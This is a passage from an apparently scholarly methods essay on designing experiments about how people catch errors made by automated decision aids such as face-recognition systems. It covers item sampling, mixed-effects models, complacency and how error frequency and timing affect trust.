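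### Why more participants are no substitute for more items

The standard error of just under 3 points holds only for the pairs used in the experiment. If everyone sees the same two mislabelled pairs and one happens to show near-doubles, adding participants won't correct for that unusual pair. *Bioacoustic Field Research*, a guide to playing recorded calls to wild primates, points out that if 40 animals hear two recordings, the conclusions apply only to those two recordings and not to the types of call they represent. Primate researchers sometimes have little choice, because recordings of leopard growls, for example, are extremely rare, as are the errors of a very accurate system.

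The uncertainty in a group's average a_w has two parts:

(standard error)² = V_items / (number of different mislabelled items) + V_answers / (total answers to them)

V_items is the variance across items in how often people catch the error, and V_answers is the remaining variance in individual answers. Recruiting more people adds answers, so it shrinks only the part due to V_answers.

How large V_items is depends on the material. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, had 30 people judge 160 pairs of faces without help. Accuracy ranged from 23% on the hardest pair to 97% on the easiest, with a standard deviation of 16 points. Some of that is noise from having only 30 answers per pair, and removing it leaves about 13 points. If the rate at which people catch wrong labels varies by as much, and averages 50%,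 the standard errors are:

| Wrongly labelled pairs | Participants | Standard error of average a_w |
|---|---|---|
| The same 2 for everyone | 40 | 10.7 points |
| The same 2 for everyone | 160 | 9.6 points |
| The same 2 for everyone | 1,000 | 9.3 points |
| 2 each, from a pool of 20 | 160 | 4.0 points |
| 2 each, different for every participant | 160 | 2.8 points |

Going from 40 participants to 1,000 barely helps, while spreading the errors over 20 pairs more than halves the standard error without adding a single trial. (The calculation ignores differences in ability between participants, which would add a little to every row.)

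An ordinary significance test leaves out the first part of the formula. For the second row it would give a standard error of 2.7 points instead of 9.6, the true figure for faces in general. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) examines this mistake in brain imaging, where researchers might show people a few nouns and a few verbs and then draw conclusions about nouns and verbs in general. In its simulations, the mistake was worst with many participants and few items. When items varied moderately, allowing for that variation shrank the standardised effects by 67% on average with 64 participants and 16 items, but by only 17% with 16 participants and 64 items. Adding participants can therefore make a researcher more confident in a result that is due to two odd photographs. The problem disappears if every participant gets a different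 set of items.

Repeating the experiment with new people but the same pairs doesn't solve the problem either, because any quirk of those pairs affects the new results too. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends using new items as well as new participants in replications, and often more items than in the original.

#### What mixed-effects models can and cannot repair

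The usual statistical remedy is a mixed-effects model with random items. It treats the items as a sample from a larger population, just as it treats the participants. A simple version for this case is:

log-odds of a right answer = b₀ + b₁ × (label is wrong) + participant + item + item × (label is wrong)

Here b₁ is the average effect of a wrong label. The participant and item terms allow people to differ in skill and pairs to differ in difficulty. The last term allows a wrong label to mislead people more on some pairs than on others.

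Such a model handles 38 items of one sort and two of the other well, and it can use all 40 to estimate how much difficulty varies. It also widens the standard error of b₁ to reflect variation among items. But only the mislabelled items provide information about the last term, and two are far too few. If everyone sees wrong labels on those two items and nobody judges them without labels, the model cannot separate the label's effect from the items' difficulty.

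Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022), in *Fixed or random?*, simulated a similar problem in ecology, with plants growing on two to eight mountains. With few mountains, the estimated variation between them was unreliable and often exactly zero. A model that estimates zero variation treats the mountains as interchangeable, and such models produced false positives about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Oberpriller and colleagues conclude that the estimates become reasonable with five or more groups, and encourage researchers to plan for at least eight. *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* also gives a minimum of five.

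Gomes (2022), in *Should I use fixed effects or random effects*, is less concerned, having found in simulations that too few groups make the estimate of variation unreliable but do little harm to the estimate of the average effect. Oberpriller and colleagues also found little harm when they simulated temperature as having the same effect on plants on every mountain. But when the effect differed between mountains, leaving the mountains out of the model raised the rate of false positives to about 20%, and to 80% with larger differences. The case where effects differ is the relevant one here, because wrong labels are surely more persuasive on some faces than on others.

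Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, objects to any focus on averages. Mixed-effects models assume that the effects of individual items lie symmetrically around their mean, but there is no reason why they should. Simonsohn argues that five to ten carefully chosen items are often enough if researchers plot the result for each one. In one study he reanalyses, the average over 20 pairs of scenarios showed a clear effect, but nearly half the pairs showed none.

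For example, the average score of 1.06 out of 2 in Carragher and colleagues' trusting group could mean that each error fooled about half the participants, or that one fooled far more than the other. Participants' scores varied, which rules out the possibility that everyone caught one error and missed the other, since everyone would then have scored exactly 1. Separate results for the four mislabelled pairs, two in each half of the test, would show whether some errors fooled more participants than others.

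### Random and fixed numbers of errors

A researcher can simulate a 95% accurate aid by giving each label an independent 5% chance of being wrong. The chance that a participant encounters no errors in 40 trials is then 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. About 27% of participants would encounter one error, 28% two, and 32% three or more.

In a sample of 160, about 21 people would have no a_w. The rest would have used aids that were described identically but differed in accuracy, since two errors in 40 trials make an aid 95% accurate and five make it 87.5% accurate. If people become more careful after noticing errors, those who met five will also have treated each one differently. Averaging participants' scores distorts the result further, because someone who met a single error scores either 0% or 100% and counts as much as someone who met five. The problem grows as the aid becomes more accurate. With an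 aid that is right 99.9% of the time, 96% of participants would meet no errors in 40 trials, and 37% would meet none in 1,000.

Fixing the number of errors each participant sees avoids these problems. Carragher and colleagues gave every participant exactly one wrong "same" answer and one wrong "different" answer in 40 trials, and Hua and colleagues did the same in each block of 26 trials. The order of trials was random, so only the position of the errors varied by chance.

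The drawback is that the errors are no longer independent. Carragher and colleagues told participants that the system was 95% accurate, so participants could work out that it would make two errors in 40 trials. A participant who felt sure of having spotted both by trial 15 would have had good reason to accept every later label. An officer at a real gate never has such a reason, because the software can always make another error. But the lack of feedback probably made the errors hard to count, and a longer session with a less exact description of the aid would make counting them harder still.

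### Where the wrong labels come from

#### The system's own output

Errors made by a real system are the most realistic, but a good system may not make any. Mueller and colleagues ran a face recognition system on 160 pairs of male faces chosen to reflect the ethnic mix of London. Only 16 pairs were mismatches. The system classified all 160 correctly, and the researchers passed on its output unchanged.

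The participants, who lived in London, knew that about 10% of the pairs would be mismatches and that the system had been more than 99.9% accurate in earlier tests. They rated each pair on a six-point scale from "definitely different" to "definitely same", saw the system's output and then rated the pair again. In one experiment, 54 people saw a similarity score from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for a match. In another, 56 people saw only the verdict.

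None of the 110 participants scored 100%, although they could have done so by copying the system's answers. Their ability to tell matches from mismatches improved by about the same amount whether they saw the system's score or only its verdict, but those who saw only the verdict were more inclined to answer "match". Those participants also gained as much confidence on borderline pairs as on clear ones, whereas those who saw the score changed their judgments more when it was far from the threshold.

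This is good evidence that people overturn correct labels even when the aid has made no real errors. It can't show how they would handle an error, because a_w is undefined for an aid that makes none. The ideal participant in this experiment would have copied every verdict without looking at the faces, but someone who did that at a passport gate would catch none of the aid's errors. Waiting for genuine errors isn't practical, because a system that is 99.9% accurate makes only one error per 1,000 pairs on average.

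#### Reversed decisions

Researchers can instead reverse some of the system's correct decisions, choosing those closest to its threshold. Human accuracy tends to follow the system's similarity scores, so errors on these borderline pairs are more realistic than errors assigned at random. Mueller and colleagues criticise earlier studies for assigning errors at random. The system that Carragher and colleagues used made two errors on 80 pairs. They reversed two more decisions so that each set of 40 would have one error on a matching pair and one on a mismatching pair. Their table of results therefore combines equal numbers of genuine and manufactured errors.

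Hua and colleagues had to create all their errors themselves, because the system was right on all 78 of their pairs. It declared a match when the similarity score was 0.4 or more. They reversed its decisions on three matching pairs, with scores of 0.42, 0.47 and 0.47, and on three mismatching pairs, with scores of 0.39, 0.35 and 0.28. Because each of the three blocks needed its own two errors, they had to include the pair at 0.28, which was not especially close to the threshold.

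Reversal can select pairs that are very hard for people. Hua and colleagues' 129 participants gave a first answer before seeing the label, and 65% of those answers were right overall. On the six reversed pairs, the reported counts imply that only about 44% were right, which is worse than guessing. After the wrong label appeared, the figure fell to about 27%. The wrong labels thus reduced the number of right answers by about 40%, but most of the mistakes in the final answers had been made before the label appeared. Looking only at the final answers, 73% of which were wrong, would therefore overstate how often people followed the aid's errors. The mislabelled pairs in Carragher and colleagues' experiment were only slightly harder than the rest, so a pair's closeness to the threshold does not reliably indicate how hard it is for people.

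Borderline reversals also leave out errors that are obvious to a person. Real systems sometimes match two faces that look clearly different, for example because they appear to be of different sexes. A human supervisor is best placed to catch these errors, so an experiment without them may make supervision look less useful than it is. Giving the aid equal numbers of false matches and false non-matches also departs from practice, where operators set the threshold to keep false matches to an acceptable level.

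The small number of errors limited what Hua and colleagues could learn about time pressure. They expected people to accept more wrong labels when they had less time to look at the faces. Accuracy on the wrongly labelled pairs fell by 44% of its initial value when participants had two seconds, by 45% when they had five and by 31% when they had ten. The pattern roughly fits the prediction, but the differences were not statistically significant. With only two errors per time limit, this null result is weak evidence that time pressure has no effect. Hua and colleagues call for a longer task, which would allow more errors at the same aid accuracy.

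#### Contradicting every first answer

A third method produces many errors by making the aid's advice depend on the user's answer. In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, Mizrak, Ozer Kirgiz and Demirel (2026) asked 462 working adults which of two countries had the larger population, in six pairs such as Germany and Colombia. The AI always recommended the country the participant had not chosen, so it was wrong exactly when the participant's first answer was right. The participant could then switch. Half the participants received a neutral message, and the other half received a warmer one in which the AI called their first choice understandable and claimed to take their perspective into account.

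| Share who switched to the AI's answer | Neutral message | Warmer message |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong (1,777 decisions) | 24.2% | 32.3% |
| AI right (995 decisions) | 26.3% | 39.4% |

The aid disagreed with the participant on every trial, and each participant received nearly four wrong recommendations on average in only six trials. Because Mizrak and colleagues assigned the messages at random, we can also conclude that the warmer message made people switch more, both when switching helped and when it hurt.

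However, the method doesn't let researchers control the aid's accuracy. The AI was right on only 36% of decisions, because the participants had been right on the other 64%. It also made more errors for participants who knew more, ranging from none for someone who got all six questions wrong to six for someone who got them all right. Comparing the two rows of the table doesn't show whether people can recognise bad advice, because the rows differ in what the participants already knew. Mizrak and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a proper test would have to vary the AI's accuracy independently.

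The artificial error rate also affects whether the warmer message appears to do harm. If first answers were equally good in both groups, final accuracy was about 58% with either message, down from 64%. If the same people had switched at the same rates with an aid that was right 95% of the time, regardless of their first answers, final accuracy would have been about 72% with the neutral message and 77% with the warmer one. Switching rates would probably change too, because such an aid would often agree with users, while the aid in the study never did. Even so, the example shows that overall accuracy from such a design is a poor guide to accuracy with an aid that seldom errs.

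### A fair test of the two aids

A researcher could test two aids that each mislabel six of 120 face pairs, instead of comparing the three-error aid with the ten-error aid directly. One would make an error about every 20 trials, and the other would make all six between trials 81 and 100.

If both aids make the same number of errors, error frequency can't explain any difference between the groups. The researcher can also truthfully tell both groups that their aid is 95% accurate, so they start with the same expectations.

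The two aids should also mislabel the same six pairs, three matching and three mismatching. Otherwise one aid might seem more misleading only because more of its errors were on lookalikes or were false matches. The instructions, display and feedback also stay the same, so the aids differ only in how their errors are arranged.

With six pairs, one odd photograph can still affect the results, so the items need counterbalancing. The researcher picks 24 pairs, divides them into four sets of six and mislabels a different set for each quarter of the participants in each group. Everyone else sees that set with correct labels. Each pair then serves as its own comparison, and the results rest on 24 mislabelled items, well above the eight that Oberpriller and colleagues encourage. *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined*, the paper behind Simonsohn's post, criticizes psychologists for usually choosing their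 items unsystematically and without documentation, so the rule for picking the 24 should be explicit. Rotating the sets requires manufactured errors, because no real system gets the same pair both right and wrong. Choosing pairs near the threshold, plus a few obvious ones, would keep the errors plausible.

An unaided group sees the same pairs in the same two orders, without labels. Its results let a researcher correct for item difficulty and fatigue. Trials 81 to 100 come late in a long session, when people may be missing more mismatches anyway, and without this group a researcher could mistake fatigue for the effect of clustered errors.

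Existing substitutes for an unaided group have weaknesses. Carragher and colleagues' participants always judged their unlabelled pairs first, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparison. In a sequential procedure, the aid can also influence people's first answers. In Mueller and colleagues' experiment with plain verdicts, the answers people gave before seeing each verdict shifted quickly towards "match" as the session went on. The shift was much more gradual among people who saw similarity scores for the same pairs, so the rarity of mismatches can't fully explain it.

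With 100 participants per aid, each group would give 600 answers to wrongly labelled pairs. The standard error of the difference between the groups would be roughly 3 points, because both groups judge the same pairs and the pairs' difficulty largely cancels out. A true difference of about nine points would produce a statistically significant result about four times in five. Detecting a much smaller difference would take several times as many participants.

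The same approach can test the effect of error frequency. A third aid could mislabel the original six pairs in their scattered positions, plus 12 others, which would make it 85% accurate. Comparing how often people catch the original six errors with the first and third aids would show whether they catch an error more often when errors are more common.

Errors confined to one kind of item are harder to test, because an aid with scattered errors can't mislabel exactly the same items. In a study of tissue images, for example, one aid might mislabel all ten images with 40% dark cells, while the comparison aid mislabels four of those and six images with a smaller share of dark cells. Both aids then make ten errors of the same type, but the fair comparison uses only the images that both mislabel. If the four images vary between participants, all ten contribute to the result, but each user of the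 comparison aid still supplies only four relevant answers.

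## How often the aid errs

Many researchers expect people to catch a smaller share of an aid's errors when the errors are rare. One common explanation is that users learn the aid is usually right, and so give its answer more weight when it contradicts their own. Another is that they stop checking, and so often have no answer of their own. Both would lower accuracy on items the aid labels incorrectly. But an officer who compares the two faces, has doubts and defers to the software may be acting sensibly, while one who doesn't look will miss even an obvious mismatch.

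### The early monitoring experiments

The habit of not checking is called complacency. Wiener used the word in 1981 for pilots who relied too much on automation, according to Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues in *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people used a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. The system's detection rate stayed either high or low for some participants and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had a constant detection rate were substantially worse at noticing its failures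 than those whose system alternated.

The comparison was between steady and changing reliability, and one of the steady systems failed often, so this result does not prove that people overlook rare errors, although it is often taken as proof. When watching for malfunctions was the only task, people noticed failures very efficiently, whatever the system's reliability. Participants with other tasks seem to have neglected the monitoring because those tasks needed their attention. Most of the experiments on face matching and diagnosis give people only one task, so this kind of complacency may be weaker there.

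Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, tested the effect of error frequency more directly. In two studies, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. As reliability increased, trust rose and monitoring got worse. Monitoring also declined as participants gained experience with the system, and it was worse when the displays were harder to read. To approximate the reliability of real equipment, the researchers also tested whether people would detect a single failure over three sessions, but this gives only one yes-or-no result per person.

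Participants who trusted the automation more also monitored it less well, according to Bailey's (2004) dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, which appears to describe the same two studies. This could be because trust weakens monitoring, or because people who fail to notice errors have less reason to distrust the system.

It is also debatable whether checking less is a fault. Some theorists consider it adaptive, as Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) explain in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*. In models of how people supervise machines, how often operators look at a source of information depends on its expected value and on the time and effort it takes to look. Suppose a check takes five seconds and reveals 80% of errors. With an aid that is right half the time, a user spends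 12.5 seconds on checks for each error caught. This rises to about two minutes with a 95% accurate aid and an hour and three quarters with a 99.9% accurate aid. Whether the checks are worth that time depends on how much harm an error does.

### When following a wrong label is reasonable

Even a user who checks every item may do best to accept most of the wrong labels. Let r be the aid's accuracy and u the user's accuracy without it. If there are two possible answers and the errors of the user and the aid are independent, then whenever they disagree:

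odds that the aid is right = [r / (1 − r)] × [(1 − u) / u]

When a user who is 80% accurate disagrees with an aid that is 95% accurate, the odds that the aid is right are 19 × ¼, or 4.75 to 1. In 1,000 trials they disagree 230 times, and the aid is right in 190 of those. A user who knows nothing else about the item should therefore adopt the aid's answer. If the aid is 70% accurate, they disagree 380 times and the user is right in 240 of those, so the user should keep their own answer.

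Someone who follows this policy catches 80% of the less accurate aid's errors and none of the more accurate aid's. The user has made the best available choice with both aids, and scores 80% with the first and 95% with the second. A researcher who looked only at catch rates might wrongly conclude that the user was severely complacent.

Real users are surer of some answers than of others, which lets them do better than this. Suppose the same user is 98% accurate on half of the items, which are clear, and 62% accurate on the other half, which are unclear, and can tell the two kinds apart. The best policy is then to keep one's own answer on any kind of item where one is more accurate than the aid:

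| Aid accuracy | Best policy | Wrong labels caught | Wrong labels let through per 1,000 trials | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Keep every answer | 80% | 80 | 80% |
| 70% | Keep clear answers, adopt the label otherwise | 49% | 153 | 84% |
| 95% | Keep clear answers, adopt the label otherwise | 49% | 25.5 | 96.5% |
| 99% | Adopt every label | 0% | 10 | 99% |

With the 95% accurate aid, this user is more accurate than either the aid or the user alone, but lets through slightly more than half of the wrong labels. In the first two rows, moving from a 60% to a 70% accurate aid nearly doubles the number of wrong labels that get through, but overall accuracy still rises because the user overturns only 7 correct labels instead of 120.

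These results depend on several assumptions, most importantly that the user's errors are independent of the aid's. If people find the items that the aid gets wrong unusually hard, a disagreement is even stronger evidence for the aid. If a user is 80% accurate overall but only 50% accurate on the items that a 95% accurate aid gets wrong, the odds that the aid is right when they disagree are 7 to 1 instead of 4.75 to 1. There is some evidence of this overlap in face matching. In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) compared a real system's similarity scores with the accuracy of 383 people. People were more accurate on matching pairs with higher scores (r = 0.56) and slightly less accurate on mismatching pairs with higher scores (r = −0.27).

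The calculation fails in the opposite direction when the aid gets every item of one recognisable kind wrong. A user who recognises such an item should reject the aid's label, however accurate the aid is overall, and its overall error rate doesn't help the user find those items.

It also assumes that the two kinds of mistake matter equally and that the two answers are about equally common, neither of which is true at a border.

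Users have to know roughly how accurate they and the aid are. Carragher and Hancock cite research showing that people have only moderate insight into their own ability to identify faces. Someone who is 80% accurate but thinks they are 96% accurate will keep answers they should give up.

### Errors caught and errors let through

A falling catch rate doesn't mean that more errors reach the final decision. The number that do is:

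wrong labels let through = number of trials × (1 − r) × (1 − catch rate)

In 1,000 trials, an aid that is 80% accurate produces 200 wrong labels. If users catch 60% of them, 80 get through. An aid that is 95% accurate produces 50 wrong labels, and if users catch only 30% of them, 35 get through. The number of uncaught errors falls by more than half, even though users catch errors at half the rate.

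Reduced checking can cancel the benefit of a better aid only if people were catching most of the errors before. Even if nobody checks the 95% accurate aid at all, it lets through no more than 50 errors per 1,000 trials. The 80% accurate aid does better than that only if its users catch more than 75% of its errors. In general, the catch rate with the worse aid has to exceed:

1 − (error rate of the better aid / error rate of the worse aid)

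Some people do catch that many in face matching. The results of Kokje and colleagues imply that a typical participant caught between 73% and 80% of the wrong labels, depending on how the researchers described the aid. But even if users caught 80% of the worse aid's errors and missed 40, they would miss more with the better aid only if they caught fewer than 20% of its errors. Users are more likely to miss more errors with the better aid in tasks where errors are easy to spot, because a vigilant user of a poor aid can catch nearly all of them.

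The count treats every error as equally harmful. If the more accurate aid's errors are worse, 35 of them could do more damage than 80 of the other aid's.

### Experiments with more and less accurate aids

#### Searching for a letter

The most direct test of error frequency is *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024), from Sandia National Laboratories. Participants searched 120 images, each showing ten letters on a cloudy background, and said whether any letter was a perfect T or all had off-centre crossbars. Without help, 37 people averaged 80% accuracy.

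In the other four experiments, a simulated aid drew a blue box around the letter it identified as a T, or drew no box if it found none. Participants knew the aid might err but not how often, and they received no feedback. The aid made false alarms (a box around an L in an image without a T) and misses (no box in an image with a T). In most versions it also sometimes boxed an L in an image that had a T elsewhere.

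In the second experiment, 208 people used aids that were 50% to 95% accurate, with equal numbers of the three types of error. A false alarm should be easy to catch, since the user only has to look at the letter in the box. Participants caught nearly all the false alarms from the less accurate aids. They caught significantly fewer with the 95% accurate aid than with the 50% accurate one, although each person saw only two false alarms from the 95% accurate aid.

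For three of the aids, Matzen and colleagues give the catch rates, which can be converted into the average number of errors that each participant let through:

| Aid accuracy | False alarms caught | False alarms let through | Misses caught | Misses let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 94% of 12 | 0.7 | 66% of 12 | 4.1 |
| 80% | 97% of 8 | 0.2 | 67% of 8 | 2.6 |
| 90% | 89% of 4 | 0.4 | 52% of 4 | 1.9 |

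When the aid's accuracy rose from 80% to 90%, the number of false alarms that participants failed to catch also rose, though the increase was tiny and may be due to chance. A drop in the catch rate can cancel out a halving of the aid's errors only if users were catching at least 50% of them to begin with, and participants had been catching nearly all the false alarms. The number of misses that participants failed to catch fell with each increase in accuracy, even though they caught a much smaller share of them with the most accurate of the three aids.

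Participants' overall accuracy rose from 87% with the 50% accurate aid to 97% with the 95% accurate aid. Someone who copied every answer would have scored 67% with the first aid and 96.7% with the second, so checking added 20 points with the first and almost nothing with the second. Copying scores higher than the aid's own accuracy because the researchers counted an error for the aid when it boxed the wrong letter in an image that contained a T, although "target present" was still the right answer.

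#### Why the later experiments disagree

The next three experiments used aids that were 70%, 80% or 90% accurate, and their results were much less consistent. In the fourth, participants caught significantly more false alarms with the 90% accurate aid than with the 80% one. In the fifth, participants caught fewer false alarms with the 70% accurate aid than with the 80% or 90% one. Aid accuracy had no significant effect on how many misses participants caught in either experiment. A more reliable aid therefore didn't lead these participants to accept more of its false alarms or misses.

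Matzen and colleagues point to a difference in recruitment. The second experiment used online workers with a record of high-quality work, but there weren't enough of them for the larger experiments that followed. The later participants caught far fewer errors overall, so there was less room for a decline.

The spread of the scores suggests a further reason. In several groups, the standard deviation of the catch rate for false alarms was 48 or 49 percentage points, close to the maximum of about 50, which would occur if half the participants caught every error and the other half caught none. When such a group averaged 49%, almost nobody in it had a catch rate near that average. The researchers excluded people who scored below 60% overall, but someone who copied every label would have passed that test with any of these aids. Each group had about 33 people, so the difference between two groups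 had a standard error of around 11 points, and a few more people copying every label in one group could reverse the pattern.

The third experiment shows the same split. When all of the aid's errors were false alarms, the average catch rate fell from 78% with the 70% accurate aid to 64% with the 90% accurate one, though this fall wasn't statistically significant. The number of participants who accepted all or nearly all of the false alarms rose from 5 to 11. If that difference is real, greater accuracy makes a few more people stop checking altogether, rather than making everyone slightly less careful.

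Response times support this reading. People who accepted a false alarm answered faster than those who rejected it, and the gap widened as the aid became more accurate. Misses produced no such gap. People who got those wrong had apparently searched the image and failed to find the T.

Some common ways of cleaning data would hide people who stop checking the aid's answers. In the shape-sorting experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the better aid was right on 82% of trials. The researchers excluded 4 of their 36 participants as disengaged because they scored below 50% on difficult shapes when this aid was wrong. These participants may have been disengaged, but a researcher studying complacency would want to count them.

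People who used the same aid also differed in how accurate they thought it was. In Sandia's second experiment, participants who overestimated the accuracy of the 50% accurate aid caught 67% of its errors, while those who judged its accuracy correctly caught 85%. Overestimating the aid may have led people to search less carefully, but missing its errors would also have made it seem more accurate than it was.

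#### Matching faces with a good aid and a poor one

Carragher and Hancock compared two aids that differed far more in accuracy. Participants judged 84 pairs of faces without an aid and then another 84 with one that was right on either 93% or 55% of pairs, so it mislabeled 6 or 38. In one experiment they knew the aid's exact accuracy, but in another they knew only that it would be right on "most" trials.

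| Accuracy | Alone | With aid |
|---|---|---|
| 93% aid, accuracy known | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| 93% aid, accuracy not known | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| 55% aid, accuracy known | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| 55% aid, accuracy not known | 76.0% | 75.0% |

The better aid helped, and the worse one did no measurable harm. Knowing an aid's accuracy in advance made no significant difference. Carragher and Hancock conclude that people can judge an aid's accuracy to some degree as they use it.

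A rough calculation supports them. Suppose participants switched to the aid's answer in a fixed share of disagreements, whether it was right or wrong. The gains from the 93% accurate aid then imply a share of 46% in the first experiment and 37% in the second. If participants had switched to the 55% accurate aid's answers equally often, their accuracy would have fallen by about 9 points in the first experiment and 8 in the second. It fell by 1 point or less, so they must have followed this aid less often, or more selectively.

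They could have learned to do so without feedback. A person who is 75% accurate will disagree with the better aid on about 29% of pairs and with the worse one on about 48%. Frequent disagreement is a sign that either the person or the aid is often wrong, and people seem to have blamed the aid for much of it.

These experiments don't show directly whether people catch a smaller share of rare errors, because they compared the two aids on overall performance. They do show that people can rely too little on a very accurate aid. In another of Carragher and Hancock's experiments, the aid was right on 97.6% of pairs and participants knew it. Their own accuracy was 75.5%, so when they disagreed with the aid, the odds were about 13 to 1 that it was right. With its help they reached only 83.5%, as though they had switched to its answer in little more than a third of disagreements.

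At the same time, accuracy fell on the pairs that this aid mislabelled, by 5 points on matching pairs and 15 on mismatching ones. These figures are imprecise because each participant saw only two wrong labels. Participants rejected many correct labels and still accepted some wrong ones, so neither "too trusting" nor "too sceptical" describes them well.

#### Advice with an explanation

Gegoff and colleagues tested whether people would use an aid better if they could see how it reached its advice. In each of 120 trials, 193 participants chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission. The aid recommended one and was correct on either 65% or 90% of trials. Half the participants saw only the aid's final scores for each vehicle, and half also saw how it calculated them. Everyone received feedback after each trial, so they could learn how reliable the aid was.

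People with the more reliable aid were faster, more accurate and more trusting. The detailed display helped with the less reliable aid, where it eliminated the extra tendency to reject correct advice. It didn't reduce acceptance of wrong advice from the more reliable aid, possibly because people had stopped checking that aid's advice and didn't read the explanation.

Gegoff and colleagues counted a trial as unreliable whenever the aid's information was inaccurate, even if its recommendation was right. The 90% reliable aid gave inaccurate information on 12 trials, so it probably made fewer than 12 wrong recommendations. Gegoff and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with a swarm of vehicles and an aid that was 70% or 90% reliable. With the more reliable aid, people accepted more correct advice but also more wrong advice, and they more often accepted advice without verifying it.

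### The same aid described in different ways

Users of a more accurate aid both expect and encounter fewer errors. Kokje and colleagues separated expectation from experience by changing only how they described the aid's accuracy. Their 94 participants judged faces with an aid that was right about 93% of the time. In one block of 48 pairs, participants believed the aid was 95% accurate, in another they believed it was 70% accurate, and in a third they had no information about its accuracy. A fourth block had no aid.

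If expectations alone made people less careful, they should have caught the fewest errors in the "95%" block. The results lean that way. For a typical participant and pair, the researchers' statistical model implies these accuracies:

| Stated accuracy | Correctly labelled pairs | Incorrectly labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 73% |
| 70% | 94% | 79% |
| Not stated | 95% | 80% |

Wrong labels did more harm when participants believed the aid was 95% accurate, and this interaction was significant in the model. But no direct comparison between descriptions was significant, for either correct or incorrect labels. Only 14 pairs in the experiment had wrong labels, and each participant saw three or four of them per block. An effect of six or seven points is plausible but far from established.

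Participants may also have given the stated figure little weight because it competed with what they saw. In a simulated warehouse task that Zhang and colleagues describe, Barg-Walkow and Rogers told participants that an aid was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable when it was always 75% reliable. Those who heard 60% or 75% underestimated its reliability, while those who heard 90% were more accurate. People clearly based their estimates on both the description and their own experience.

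### False alarms and misses

People can also behave differently with two equally accurate aids if one mostly gives false alarms and the other mostly misses targets. Researchers who study warning systems distinguish compliance, which means acting on the aid's report of a target, from reliance, which in this narrower sense means taking the absence of a report as a sign that there is no target.

The error rate that matters to a user is the rate for the particular label on the screen, which overall accuracy can hide. Suppose two aids each label 1,000 images, half of which contain a target, and each makes 100 errors, so both are 90% accurate. The first makes only false alarms. It reports 600 targets, of which 500 are real, and is always right when it reports none. The second makes only misses. Its 400 reports are all correct, but 100 of the 600 images it passes over contain a target. A user should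 therefore check the images in which the first aid reports a target and those in which the second reports no target.

People do seem to make this distinction. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) had 68 participants monitor drones with a collision-warning aid that was prone either to misses or to false alarms. Compliance was higher with the miss-prone aid, and reliance was higher with the one prone to false alarms. The researchers had made the two types of error equally noticeable, and trust fell by a similar amount with both. A single trust rating would therefore not have shown that participants used the two aids in opposite ways.

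Errors in real tasks usually differ in how easy they are to notice. In the Sandia experiments, participants could check a false alarm by looking at one letter, but they had to search all ten to find a missed target. They caught fewer misses than false alarms in every condition for which Matzen and colleagues report both. Participants without an aid found about 74% of the targets, while those in the second experiment found only 52% of the targets that the 90% accurate aid missed. The true loss may be larger, because the people in the second experiment were better workers than those who searched without an aid.

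Warnings did little to change this. Participants who knew that misses were the most serious error and had been asked to look for them caught 30% to 32% of them. Those given a general warning about the aid's errors caught 35% to 41%. An indirect instruction worked best. With the 70% accurate aid, people caught 51% of misses when the researchers stressed the importance of images without a target, compared with 28% when they stressed all images equally. Participants apparently responded by looking more closely at the images without a box, where the missed targets were.

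The mix of errors may also affect how carefully people check. In the third experiment, some versions of the 90% accurate aid made 12 errors that were all either false alarms or misses, in different proportions:

| Errors made by the 90% accurate aid | False alarms caught | Misses caught |
|---|---|---|
| 4 false alarms, 8 misses | 50% | 26% |
| 6 of each | 62% | 36% |
| 8 false alarms, 4 misses | 89% | 44% |

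As false alarms became more common and misses rarer, participants caught a larger share of both, though the increase for misses fell just short of significance. Only the increase for false alarms fits the idea that rare errors are harder to catch. Vigilance may depend on how many errors people notice rather than on how many the aid makes. Obvious false alarms would then remind users to check everything, while unnoticed misses would leave them as confident as before. The evidence is thin, however, because no comparable pattern appeared with the aids that were 70% or 80% accurate.

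If the explanation is right, passport gates are a difficult case. Suppose one traveller in 1,000 is an impostor. A gate that only just met the European limits of 0.1% for wrong acceptances and 5% for wrong rejections would reject about 50,000 genuine travellers for every impostor it admitted. Its operator would get daily practice at overruling wrong rejections, but might work for years without encountering a wrong acceptance.

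## When in the sequence the errors come

Two hypotheses make opposite predictions about when in a session a single error by the aid does the most harm. The early-error hypothesis is that an error does the most harm at the start, because the user has no record of good advice to weigh against it. The late-error hypothesis is that an error does the most harm near the end, because people give extra weight to recent events (recency bias) and few correct labels follow to repair the damage.

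Both hypotheses can be true of the same person, because trust over a whole session and trust at the end of it are different quantities.

### One error at the start or at the end

A simple rule illustrates this. Let trust run from 0 to 1. Each correct label closes 10% of the gap between trust and 1, and each wrong label takes away 40% of trust:

after a correct label: new trust = trust + 0.1 × (1 − trust)

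after a wrong label: new trust = 0.6 × trust

The two percentages are illustrative and don't come from data. If trust starts at 0.5 and the aid makes one error in 14 trials, the rule gives these results:

| | Error on trial 1 | Error on trial 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust just before the error | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Trust just after the error | 0.30 | 0.52 |
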